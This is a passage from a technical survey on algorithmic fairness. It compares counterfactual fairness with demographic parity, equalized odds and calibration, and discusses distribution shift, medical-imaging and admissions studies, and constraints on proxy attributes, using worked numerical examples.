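| Approved only in group 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Approval rate in each group** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Decisions that would not change** | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If λ is the share of people whom the lender would approve whichever group they were in, the share of unchanged decisions is 2λ, and the records are compatible with any λ from 0 to one half. Adding more variables to the dataset doesn't help in general. Fawkes and Evans extend the example with any number of variables unrelated to the first two, so that every testable independence holds, and the share of unchanged decisions can still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. They conclude that no set of independences implies any bound on the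 degree of invariance.

The approval rates can still bound the share of decisions that would stay the same if the applicant's group were different. Their formula implies that if the rates are p and q, this share lies between |p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|. For example, if a lender approves 90% of each group, at least 80% of its decisions would stay the same. The rates constrain this share least when both are near one half.

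Something like mixture 2 occurs in practice, in a less extreme form. In the hiring test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average racial gap but gave different answers to the two versions of many profiles. The researchers could see this only because they had both versions of each profile.

Fawkes and Evans also show that among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the required independences, almost none are exactly invariant. "Almost none" here means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has probability zero of being one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half. In the table, only the third mixture is exactly invariant.

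The other result restricts invariant predictors, in almost all discrete models, to variables that A does not influence. In their example of an exception, A is a coin toss and X is 2A plus a second coin toss. A function that only checks whether X is even is invariant, because changing A changes X by exactly 2. If changing A sometimes changed X by 1 instead, the function would no longer be invariant. The proof expresses invariance as a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities, and such an equation holds either for all values of those probabilities or for almost none.

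These two results concern exact invariance. A predictor fails even if its prediction would change for only one applicant in a million, so a developer can't use the results to estimate how far from invariance a predictor is likely to be.

They do make it harder to rely on faithfulness. Statisticians usually defend faithfulness with a similar argument, that influences drawn at random almost never cancel exactly, which is reasonable when nobody has tuned the influences. If an auditor finds that a predictor satisfies demographic parity without having been adjusted to do so, the best explanation may well be that A has no influence on it. But a training penalty adjusts a predictor until its output is independent of A, and one way to achieve that is to make A's influences cancel. Faithfulness is therefore least plausible when a developer has enforced the measure in the hope of obtaining counterfactual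 fairness, which is the case where Anthis and Veitch most need it.

### The calibration claim and the constant predictor

A predictor that gives everyone the same score is counterfactually fair in every causal graph, and it also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But it satisfies calibration across groups only if Y is independent of A in the data, because comparing people with the same score means comparing the whole groups. So under selection on predictors, where Y and A are associated, counterfactual fairness does not imply calibration.

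Suppose the bank's customers have low, middle or high incomes, and 50%, 70% and 90% of them respectively repay their loans, whatever their group. The incomes of the two groups of customers differ because of who chooses this bank:

| | Low | Middle | High | Overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Group 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

A constant predictor misses calibration by 18 points. A predictor that scores people at 50%, 70% or 90% according to their income satisfies calibration. But if the bank uses these scores to approve everyone with a middle or high income, calibration fails again. Among approved customers, 85% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 repay, because more of those in group 1 have high incomes. The decision is still counterfactually fair because it depends only on income, which A does not influence.

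The proof by Anthis and Veitch goes wrong when it replaces the prediction f(X) with the unaffected part W. The replacement is harmless for the other two measures, because if W is independent of A, either overall or among people with the same label, so is every function of W. Calibration, however, conditions on the prediction. Although Y and A are not associated among people with the same W, they may be associated among people with the same f(X), because people with different W can receive the same prediction.

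Conversely, a score can pass a group fairness test without being counterfactually fair. Suppose the bank scores people by income and then takes two points off anyone whose first name is typical of group 0. Everyone with a score of 88 has a high income, so 90% of them repay in both groups. At every other score, the repayment rate is also the same in both groups. The score is therefore calibrated across groups, in the sense that repayment is independent of group given the score. But some customers would have scored two points more if they had belonged to the other group and had a different name. The example doesn't depend on causal effects cancelling out, so assuming faithfulness does not rule it out.

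| Claimed equivalence | Counterfactual fairness implies the measure | The measure implies counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, under measurement error | Yes | Only if no influences of A cancel, within or between people |
| Equalized odds, under selection on the label | Yes | Only if none cancel among people with the same label |
| Calibration, under selection on predictors | Only if the prediction keeps everything that W reveals about Y | Only with a stronger assumption, such as that no score based on X could be more accurate |

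The assumption in the last cell makes the calibration test redundant, because the most accurate score in this graph depends only on W and is therefore counterfactually fair.

The reverse direction can also hold more generally under the weaker definition of invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that this invariance is equivalent to a conditional independence, provided the conditioning set blocks every non-causal path between A and the prediction and contains nothing downstream of A on a causal path. Ability serves as this set in the work of Generali Lince and colleagues. If the set includes a variable through which A affects the prediction, the independence again does not guarantee this invariance.

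### What a failed test shows

Failing the test supports a firmer conclusion than passing it. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley admissions case, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if no unmeasured variable influences both the outcome and either sex or department, so a valid test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. The size of the gap also gives a minimum for the share of people whose decision would change with their group. By the formula above, if a lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other and nothing influences both group and decision, at least 30% of applicants would have received a different decision had they belonged to the other group.

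A failed test shows that the attribute influences the outcome by some route, but people can still disagree about whether that route is acceptable, so the failure is not yet evidence of wrongdoing. For example, Berkeley's admissions easily fail the test because it admitted a larger share of men than of women, but the basic definition of counterfactual fairness forbids sex from influencing admission even through applicants' choice of department.

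A group fairness test can show counterfactual fairness only if the causal graph is right. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a setting where the graph may be wrong. They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs and had five annotators reject poor edits, which left 230 images from one collection of faces and 144 from another. One classifier had to recognise blond hair and another smiles.

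Making two photograph classifiers more counterfactually fair did not make either one fairer between groups. An ordinary blond-hair classifier gave a different output for 10.3% of the photographs after they were edited. Training it to give the same output for both versions of a photograph reduced this to 2.5%, but the largest gap between the sexes under equalized odds rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. For the smile classifier, the share of changed outputs fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, and the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

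Jung and colleagues blame hair length for the equalized-odds gap. The attribute A in their study is a set of visible characteristics, such as facial hair and jaw shape. These don't affect hair length, so it belongs to the unaffected part W, but it is still correlated with A. A counterfactually fair classifier can therefore rely on it. They prove that the equalized-odds gap of such a classifier can be no larger than its sensitivity to a feature of this kind. When they edited hair length instead of sex, the ordinary blond-hair classifier changed its answer for 15.3% of photographs and the counterfactually trained one for 20.4%. When they also trained the latter to rely less on such features, the rate fell to 10.9% and the equalized-odds gap to 13.2 points.

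The editing test shows that sex-related features had little effect on the predictions, despite the 51-point gap. An auditor who had assumed that every correlation with A came from A's own influence would have wrongly taken the gap as proof that these features drove the predictions.

### Whether enforcing the test works in practice

Veitch and colleagues describe the independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance, for two reasons. The independence concerns distributions, whereas invariance concerns individual cases. A can also influence a prediction that looks independent of it, for instance at values of A that are missing from the data (an auditor with records on only two ethnic groups cannot see how the model would treat a third). Veitch and colleagues still regard the independence as the closest thing to invariance that one can detect in ordinary data, and their experiments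 support using it, since the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to changes in A.

The examples by Silva and by Fawkes and Evans show which predictors *could* pass the test, but training does not pick among them at random. Suppose an X-ray classifier satisfies equalized odds while using one rule for men and another for women. Both rules must then correctly identify the same share of sick patients and the same share of healthy ones. If the disease's mark on the scan does not depend on sex, and the rest of the scan reveals only sex, applying the men's rule to everyone would give the same rates, so the classifier gains no accuracy by treating the sexes differently.

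In the hospital example, demographic parity was the wrong penalty, and a model forced to satisfy it became more accurate by using sex to compensate. This gives some reason to expect what Veitch and colleagues found, that the matching penalty produces nearly invariant predictors and the mismatched one does harm. But the two-rule classifier is no less accurate than the invariant one, so the training objective does not rule it out.

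Jung and colleagues report less favourable results. They trained classifiers with five group fairness methods and tested them on the edited photographs. For blond hair, the share of changed answers fell from 10.3% to between 4.6% and 9.1%, depending on the method. For smiles, it changed little, from 18.1% to between 15.8% and 18.7%, although one method had cut the equalized-odds gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points. Jung and colleagues call the effect minimal and suggest that faithfulness may not hold for these classifiers. "Minimal" describes the smile results better than the blond-hair results, and with 144 edited photographs, two percentage points are about three images.

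## What constraining a predictor does to its accuracy

Whether a constraint lowers a predictor's accuracy depends on the population in which we measure it. The hospital archive described earlier has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the disease. Suppose now that the mark on the scan gives the right diagnosis only 70% of the time in either sex, and that the rest of the scan reveals only the patient's sex. The most accurate predictor for this archive calls every man ill and every woman healthy, because even a man without the mark has a 63% chance of being ill. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the mark.

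| Population | Men who are ill | Women who are ill | Accuracy using sex | Accuracy using the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive | 80% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| No association | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed association | 20% | 80% | 20% | 70% |

The constraint lowers accuracy by 10 points in the archive, but raises it by 20 points where sex and disease are unrelated and by 50 where their association is reversed.

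### When nothing changes after training

If the model will serve the same population it learned from, a constraint can only rule out predictors, so it cannot improve on the best one. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) shows that the extra loss from requiring counterfactual fairness depends entirely on how strongly the label depends on A. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) proves a related result for training methods that make a model's internal features independent of A. When training and test data have the same distribution, if these methods remove information about A that an ordinary model would have used, they also lose information that helps to predict the label. The proof assumes that an ordinary model uses such information only if it helps in the training data,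 and therefore in the test data too.

An experiment on medical images tested this with eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In every combination, the constrained model was about as accurate as the ordinary one, or less accurate, for both groups. Most benchmarks split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so the constraint is bound to appear either useless or harmful to accuracy.

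### Shifts that keep the causal graph

Veitch and colleagues studied what happens when the association between A and Y changes but the causal relationships do not. They call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same overall distribution of Y, and differ only in the distribution of a confounder or in the selection rule. For example, a shop might sell few books when it trains a model and many when it uses the model, or the training data might include only films with at least 100 reviews while the model has to rate all films.

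The distribution of Y has to stay the same because any good score depends on how common the label is. In the example, the mark means a 70% chance of disease if half of all patients are ill, but only a 21% chance if a tenth are.

The theorem says that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in every causally compatible population. It holds in three cases:

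- The task is anti-causal.
- The task is in the causal direction, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The task is in the causal direction, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of W and the confounder on Y simply add up.

The proof uses the fact that, for squared error or cross-entropy, the best predictor based on W is the expected label given W, or E[Y | W]. It is therefore enough to show that this quantity stays the same. In the anti-causal case, Bayes' rule gives

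P(Y | W) = P(W | Y) P(Y) / P(W).

P(Y) is the same by assumption. P(W | Y) is the same because, once we know whether a patient is ill, the confounder and the selection rule give no further information about the mark. P(W) is also the same, because P(Y) and P(W | Y) determine it.

The last case needs its extra condition because the confounder could otherwise reverse the association between W and the outcome. Suppose half of all reviews mention the price. Among clothing reviews, readers find 80% of those that mention it helpful and 20% of the others. Among book reviews, these percentages are reversed. If 90% of reviews are about clothing, mentioning the price raises the chance that a review is helpful from 26% to 74%. If only 10% are about clothing, mentioning the price lowers that chance from 74% to 26%. Even unlimited training data from the first population would not reveal the right rule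 for the second.

### The worst case

This theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A developer who doesn't know where a model will be used may want the minimax predictor, the one that performs best in its own worst population. Veitch and colleagues show that this predictor need not be invariant. The shadow example is based on their counterexample. The shadow appears only on scans of men with the disease, so it improves prediction in any population that includes such men.

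The best invariant predictor is minimax if the theorem's conditions hold, the association is purely spurious and the data satisfy overlap, meaning that no group has only one value of the label. If a predictor that uses sex beats the invariant one in some hospital, it must do better on certain combinations of sex and diagnosis, such as ill men and healthy women. A selection rule that keeps only healthy men and ill women then produces a compatible population in which that predictor does worse than the invariant one. Without overlap, there may be no such people to select. For example, if no woman ever has the disease, a model can safely use sex to rule it out for women.

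A developer may not care about the worst case. In the opening example, the predictor that relies on sex is more accurate than the invariant one as long as over 70% of men and under 30% of women are ill. A hospital that is sure its referral rules will not change would lose 10 points of accuracy by using the invariant predictor, to protect against a change that may never happen.

### Product reviews under a changed association

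Veitch and colleagues tested their prediction on the two Amazon review tasks from their word-swap experiment. They used 58,393 training reviews for helpfulness and 157,616 for the "Clothing" tag. In the training data, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label. The test sets varied these shares while keeping the label equally common overall.

The ordinary model relied on sentiment, and its accuracy fell steeply as the association between sentiment and helpfulness reversed. When 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful, it was less accurate than random guessing. Models trained with the penalty that matches the graph lost much less accuracy. On data like the training set, they were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model, as the theory predicts, because they did not use the association.

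The helpfulness test does not quite match the shift that the theorem describes. The researchers varied the association by changing the vote thresholds, so the label's definition differs between test sets, not the products people reviewed. For the "Clothing" tag, they selected different subsets of reviews, which does fit the theorem.

### Equalized odds and risk invariance

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, reached a similar conclusion without individual counterfactuals. They call a predictor risk invariant if its average loss is the same in every population of a given family. They study the purely spurious anti-causal case, in which the label Y and the sensitive attribute A both influence the input, and the model can recover from the input everything that the label contributes to it. The populations differ only in P(A | Y), such as the share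 of pneumonia patients who are women.

Equalized odds implies risk invariance in this graph, and the proof is short. Let R_ay be the average loss among people with attribute a and label y. The graph implies that scans of, say, women with pneumonia look alike in every population of the family, so R_ay does not change. The total loss in population t is

R_t = Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P_t(A = 0 | Y = y) R_0y + P_t(A = 1 | Y = y) R_1y].

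Under equalized odds, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, so R_0y = R_1y. The bracket is then a weighted average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights doesn't change its value.

A predictor that gives everyone the same score is risk-invariant, so risk invariance alone does not make a predictor good. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant predictor is E[Y | W], which satisfies equalized odds. Requiring equalized odds therefore sacrifices no performance if the goal is the best performance that stays constant across the family, though it usually lowers accuracy in the training population. Demographic parity conflicts with this goal whenever A and Y are associated, because it then rules out E[Y | W].

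### The chest X-ray test

Makar and D'Amour tested these claims on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from a public dataset, all showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They selected the training data so that 30% of cases had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then built six test populations, setting both 90% shares to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% and keeping pneumonia equally common in all six.

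They compared an ordinary neural network with three that had an MMD penalty. One had the marginal penalty, one the conditional penalty, and one a marginal penalty on reweighted data, in which each case gets the weight

P(Y = y) P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a),

which makes sex and pneumonia independent. With these training data, an X-ray of a man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times and one of a woman with pneumonia about 0.4 times.

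The ordinary network had the highest AUC in the training population, but its AUC fell quickly as the association weakened and reversed. The marginal penalty made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction, much as parity did in the earlier hospital example. The conditional penalty reduced but did not eliminate the reliance on sex. The reweighted penalty gave a lower AUC than the ordinary network and the conditional penalty in the training population, but a higher AUC than both in the populations least like the training population.

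Among the four methods, those that violated equalized odds less also had less variation in loss across the six populations. This pattern did not hold for demographic parity, since the marginal penalty produced a smaller parity gap than the reweighted penalty but its loss varied more.

In theory, the conditional and reweighted penalties should both have worked. Makar and D'Amour attribute the difference in results to small samples. Training used batches of 64 X-rays, so a typical batch contained about 19 pneumonia patients, only two of them men. The conditional penalty had to compare those two men with 17 women. Reweighting avoids splitting the batch by diagnosis, but it becomes unstable when some weights are very large. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking whether the conditional penalty has similar values on training and validation data, and switching to the reweighted penalty if it does not.

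A developer who chooses the strength of the penalty by accuracy on held-out training data will tend to choose a weak one, because relying on sex improves accuracy on that data. Makar and D'Amour discarded every setting at which the value of the penalty was significantly above zero, then chose the most accurate model from the rest.

### Real hospitals and other kinds of bias

All six test populations came from the same dataset and differed only in how the researchers sampled it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead tested models on data from other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, and tested them on five outside datasets. On the Boston data, some of the alternatives closed most of the gap in error rates between groups with little loss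 of AUC, although calibration often got worse.

Models with equal error rates in Boston often had unequal ones elsewhere. Out of 16 combinations of disease and sensitive attribute, five showed a negative correlation between models' fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere, and three showed only a weak positive one. In another test, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

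The proof that equalized odds implies risk invariance assumes that scans of ill women look the same everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that both the images and the disease rates differed significantly between sites, and that models with a higher AUC in Boston consistently had a higher AUC elsewhere. Accuracy at the original site therefore predicted accuracy much better after a real change of hospital than after associations were reversed in the simulated tests. Still, choosing the models whose internal features revealed least about A led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the models with the smallest gap in Boston.

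Jones and colleagues biased training sets by altering one group's images, removing some of its cases so that the disease rate changed, or corrupting its labels, then tested the models on unbiased data. Their constraint, which makes the features independent of A overall, made the disadvantaged group's predictions more accurate only when they had altered the images and the sensitive attribute was easy to recognise. When the attribute was hard to recognise, the constraint made predictions less accurate for both groups. Overall independence is the wrong constraint for an anti-causal task where disease rates differ, so its failure in that case is not evidence against the constraint that matches the task's causal structure.

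### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch ask how a counterfactually fair predictor compares with all others, not only with other fair ones. They imagine training on data with selection effects and measuring accuracy in a population without them. Nothing influences A in their graphs and the association is purely spurious, so in this unbiased population A carries no information about the label. The most accurate predictor there is E[Y | W], which is counterfactually fair. Their theorem says that the best fair predictor in the biased data is this same predictor, under either of two conditions:

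- The bias comes from selection on the label, and the label is equally common in both populations.
- The bias comes from selection on predictors.

The label must be equally common in the dataset and the population, which is a demanding requirement. In the paper's example, ill people are more likely to have lab work, so illness would be more common in the dataset than in the population, and the scores would need adjusting. Under selection on predictors, the most accurate predictor is already counterfactually fair, so with enough data the constraint has no effect.

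There is no such theorem for measurement error. A model trained on reported crimes learns to predict reports, and removing the influence of race does not make those reports a record of who committed a crime.

Anthis and Veitch also measured accuracy in their experiment on the Adult income records. The ordinary predictor had A as an input.

| Bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data | Trained on unbiased data |
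|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Under selection on the label, the fair predictor is 1.6 points less accurate than the ordinary predictor on the biased data and about one point more accurate on the unbiased data, where it matches a model trained on that population. Under measurement error, it is also more accurate than the ordinary predictor on the unbiased data, but almost five points less accurate than a model trained on correct labels. The gains are modest, and Anthis and Veitch created both the attribute and the biases to fit their graphs.

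### When fairness constraints make decisions worse

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a much less favourable account of causal constraints. They consider a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants and knows each one's race and test score. Everyone with a say in the policy wants more graduates and either wants more students from an underrepresented group or is neutral about it. They may disagree about how much diversity is worth. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

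u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if in the underrepresented group, otherwise 0],

where λ ≥ 0 differs from person to person.

"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that, for several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, every policy that satisfies the definition is strongly Pareto dominated in almost every population. In admissions, for example, a college could adopt another policy, without adding places, that everyone with a stake in the decision would prefer. The theorem assumes that these people agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but their preferences can otherwise differ.

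Counterfactual fairness can even force the college to hold a lottery, in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an averaged version, which requires that among applicants with the same race and score, the share admitted would be the same if their race were different. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must therefore have a chance equal to the average over the scores she might have had in the other group. Since no one's chance is higher than hers, the average can equal hers only if every chance in it does. If she could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same maximum chance. The rest of her own group must then have it too, because the rule also makes their chances equal to averages over the other group.

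A small example shows why nobody would choose this lottery. Suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and weak ones 30%. The underrepresented group has 40 strong applicants and the other group has 60. A lottery admits about 50 applicants from each group, and about 60 of the 100 graduate. If the college instead admits 40 strong and 11 weak applicants from the underrepresented group and 49 strong applicants from the other group, about 83 graduate. The college also admits 51 students from the underrepresented group instead of about 50.

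Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 applicants. For each fairness definition they tested, some other policy produced both more graduates and more diversity. The college could avoid a lottery if a change of race would shift every applicant's score by exactly the same number of points. It could then satisfy counterfactual fairness with cut-offs that differ by that number, but Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

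Ordinary, non-causal equalized odds has the same problem. An efficient policy admits everyone above a cut-off in each group. If admission rates must be equal among applicants who would graduate, one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, which could then hold only by coincidence.

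The theorem does not cover people who value equal treatment for its own sake. Someone who objects to different cut-offs for different races might prefer a policy without them, even if it produces fewer graduates and less diversity. Anti-discrimination law may also forbid such cut-offs.

### Why the results are compatible

Anthis and Veitch measure how well a predictor matches labels, while Nilforoshan and colleagues measure the consequences of decisions about who gets scarce places. An accurate score is not enough to decide whom to admit, since a college may also value diversity. Even if the college cared only about graduation, the two results would differ because they concern different populations.

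In the admissions example, race influences educational opportunities, which influence both test scores and preparation for college, and preparation influences graduation. The association between race and graduation is therefore not purely spurious, and it exists among the applicants the college has to choose between. The test score belongs to the shared part of the input. The unaffected part W is empty, so a fair policy has no information to use. In the unbiased population of Anthis and Veitch, by contrast, W contains all the information in the input about the label.

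For counterfactual fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues also make a technical assumption about two estimates of an applicant's chances of graduating, one from her actual record and one from the record she would have had in the other group. They assume that the two estimates vary freely enough that neither determines the other. The unbiased population violates this assumption because the two estimates are always equal. A college there could rank applicants by W, which would be counterfactually fair and produce as many graduates as possible.

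## When the proxies must be constrained as well

A developer who has constrained the sensitive attribute may still need to constrain its proxies. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on captioned images. The model may associate pilots with men even if its developers have removed that association from the data, because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear more often with men in other images.

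### Three remedies for 100 images

Suppose a developer has 50 images of men and 50 of women, and half of each group is labeled "pilot". Some of the images show machines.

| | Images | Labelled "pilot" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with machines | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| Men without machines | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| Women with machines | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Women without machines | 35 | 14 | 40% |

The label is balanced between the sexes, with 25 pilots each. But pilots appear in 32 of the 50 images with machines and 18 of the 50 without, so a predictor that uses only the presence of machines scores images at 64% or 36%. Men therefore average 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 36% = 55.6%, and women average 44.4%.

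The label is balanced only because two associations cancel. Images with machines are 33 percentage points more likely to show a pilot, whichever sex the person is, and machines are 40 points more common in images of men. Together, these differences favour men by about 13 points. But among images with machines, and also among those without, women are 13 points more likely than men to be pilots. The predictor has no access to sex, so it mostly learns the association that favours men.

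The developer could make the predictions independent of sex, make them independent of machines, or reweight the images so that machines are independent of sex. If machines are the predictor's only input, either constraint on its predictions forces it to score everyone at 50%. Real images also show the person, so the last two columns of the table describe a predictor that also detects sex and gives the most accurate yes-or-no answers. Where several predictors tie, the table shows one. All figures are for the original 100 images.

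| Remedy | Average score for men and women, from machines only | Men and women called pilots, from machines and sex | Images right, from machines and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6%, 44.4% | 70%, 30% | 64 |
| Predictions independent of sex | 50%, 50% | 30%, 30% | 60 |
| Predictions independent of machines | 50%, 50% | 0%, 60% | 54 |
| Machines independent of sex in the data | 56.7%, 43.3% | 70%, 30% | 64 |

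The predictor makes its answers independent of sex by giving the label "pilot" to all 15 women with machines but only 15 of the 35 men with machines. It therefore treats men and women in similar images differently, much as the parity constraint did in the hospital example.

Making predictions independent of machines does far worse. The predictor classifies 15 women with machines and 15 women without them as pilots, and no men at all. Its predictions are unrelated to machines, but the gap between the sexes is now 60 points. Constraining a proxy does not control the attribute's influence if the model can detect the attribute in some other way.

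Reweighting slightly widens the gap in scores. To show machines in half of each sex's images, the developer counts each man with machines 0.71 times and each man without them 1.67 times, and swaps these weights for women. The label is then no longer balanced, since 43% of men and 57% of women are now pilots. The predictor that sees only machines learns a score of 67% for images with machines and 33% for images without them, and the gap on the original images rises from 11.2 to 13.3 points. The predictor that also recognises sex keeps the same scores, because the share of pilots in each of the four rows doesn't change.

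A better version includes equal numbers of men and women in each combination of label and machines. A predictor trained on these data scores images at 64% or 36%, and using sex would not improve its predictions. But on the original images, men still average 55.6% and women 44.4% because the men's images contain more machines, just as a gap remained after the lender reweighted its postcodes.

### Graphs in which a proxy needs attention

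Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a causal graph to explain why balancing the label may not be enough. They treat the task as anti-causal, with the label Y, the attribute A and the proxy P all influencing the image. Suppose the image shows a panel of dials. Both cockpits and other machines have dials, so the panel D depends on Y and on P. If A and P share a cause, the following path is open:

A ← common cause → P → D → f(X).

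Balancing Y against A does not block this path, because Y is not on it. Any reasonable predictor of "pilot" uses the dials, so its predictions depend on sex. Balancing P against A removes the link between them in the training data. Constraining the predictions to be independent of A also works, but only by making the model discard some of the information the dials provide about pilots.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' argument assumes that balancing leaves no association between Y and P. They note that in practice an association may remain, with associations that cancel each other out, as in the pilot example.

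The argument also requires the developer to balance every proxy, because balancing only some can increase the dependence on A. Suppose the dials raise men's average score by 10 points relative to women's, and uniforms raise women's by 8, leaving a 2-point gap in favour of men. If the developer balances machines but not uniforms, the gap becomes 8 points in favour of women.

A proxy can also have its own association with the label. If older people are more often pilots in the data, a model can learn to use signs of age, and a constraint on sex may not prevent this. The developer must then decide, as with sex, which constraint fits the relation between age and the label.

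### When nobody recorded the attribute

Developers often have to work with proxies. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) list legal restrictions, privacy concerns and refusal to answer among the reasons why data on race or sex are missing. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion.

*Proxy Fairness* (2018) suggests constraining predictions across proxy groups in the hope that this also helps the real ones. A college might use applicants' last names in place of their ethnic backgrounds, for instance. This is certain to work if the proxy blocks every path between the attribute and the predictions, so that f(X) ⊥ A | P. In that case,

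P(f | A = a) = Σ_p P(f | P = p) × P(P = p | A = a).

If the predictions are also independent of P, P(f | P = p) is the same for every p, and the sum no longer depends on a. In the pilot example, this condition holds for the predictor that detects only machines but not for the one that also detects sex.

Another option is to guess each person's group and constrain predictions across the guessed groups. Let e₁ be the share of guessed group 1 that really belongs to group 0, and e₀ the share of guessed group 0 that really belongs to group 1. If wrong guesses are unrelated to the predictions within each true group, each guessed group's average is a mixture of the true averages, and

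measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₀).

If a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other group, a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. Exact parity across the guessed groups still implies exact parity across the true ones, unless the guesses carry no information about the true groups. A developer who tolerates a small true gap has to set a tighter limit on the gap between the guessed groups. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) proves a result of this kind, that a constraint on the true attribute is equivalent to a rescaled constraint on the noisy one.

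But the errors are often related to the predictions. The lender in the first section made this kind of error when it approved half of each guessed group but 65% and 35% of the true groups. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) reports that adding fairness constraints without accounting for the noise can even reduce fairness.

The method US regulators have used most to estimate a person's race starts with the racial make-up of people with the same surname and adjusts it for where members of each group live. It assumes surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which fails when relatives live near each other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared such estimates with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance premiums. The errors varied with the racial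 make-up and wealth of each postal area and stayed correlated with premiums after the usual controls. As a result, the estimates understated some racial gaps and overstated others.

A false impression of fairness can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) guessed race from last names in the COMPAS reoffending records. Some models had a gap of 0.02 between the guessed groups but more than 0.10 between the true ones. The guesses also made one type of model look fairer than another when it was less fair.

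Zhu and colleagues correct for this by using three separate guesses of the attribute. They work out how often each guess is wrong from how often the guesses agree, even if nobody knows the truth. With two groups, the unknowns are the size of one group and two error rates for each guess, seven in total. Three yes-or-no guesses have eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply exactly seven independent numbers. Two guesses would supply only three numbers for five unknowns. The method worked on Compas with guesses that were only 69% accurate, and using such inaccurate guesses also gives people some privacy. But the guesses must make their errors independently, which is unlikely if they are based on the same address or surname.

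Using each person's estimated probability of belonging to each group, rather than a definite guess, can also help. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, a method that used these probabilities matched or outperformed earlier methods that did not use the protected attribute at prediction time. Replacing the probabilities with definite guesses gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

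### When a further constraint is redundant or harmful

If the predictions already satisfy the right constraint on A, adding one on P may be redundant. For example, in an anti-causal task, P may belong to the unlinked part of the input, such as a suffix whose choice depends on A alone. The unaffected part W is then independent of both A and P among cases with the same label, so a predictor that uses only W satisfies f(X) ⊥ P | Y without a separate constraint on P.

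In other cases, the extra constraint destroys useful information. In the pilot example, the predictor that satisfies parity between the sexes classifies 60 images correctly. If the developer also requires its predictions to be independent of machines, no predictor based on sex and machines can classify more than 50 correctly. This removes the incentive to treat men and women with machines differently, but only because the predictor can no longer predict anything. Useful information is also lost if the proxy is a resolving variable, such as department choice at Berkeley, because the constraint then forbids an influence that the analyst has decided to allow.

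A developer might instead require predictions to be independent of sex among people with the same value of the proxy, or f(X) ⊥ A | P. This goes wrong if the proxy is a collider, as department may be at Berkeley. If sex and skill both influence which department people apply to, the men and women within a department can differ in skill even if men and women overall do not. A score based only on skill would then be penalized for a gap that arises from comparing people within departments.

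### Four tests of data balancing

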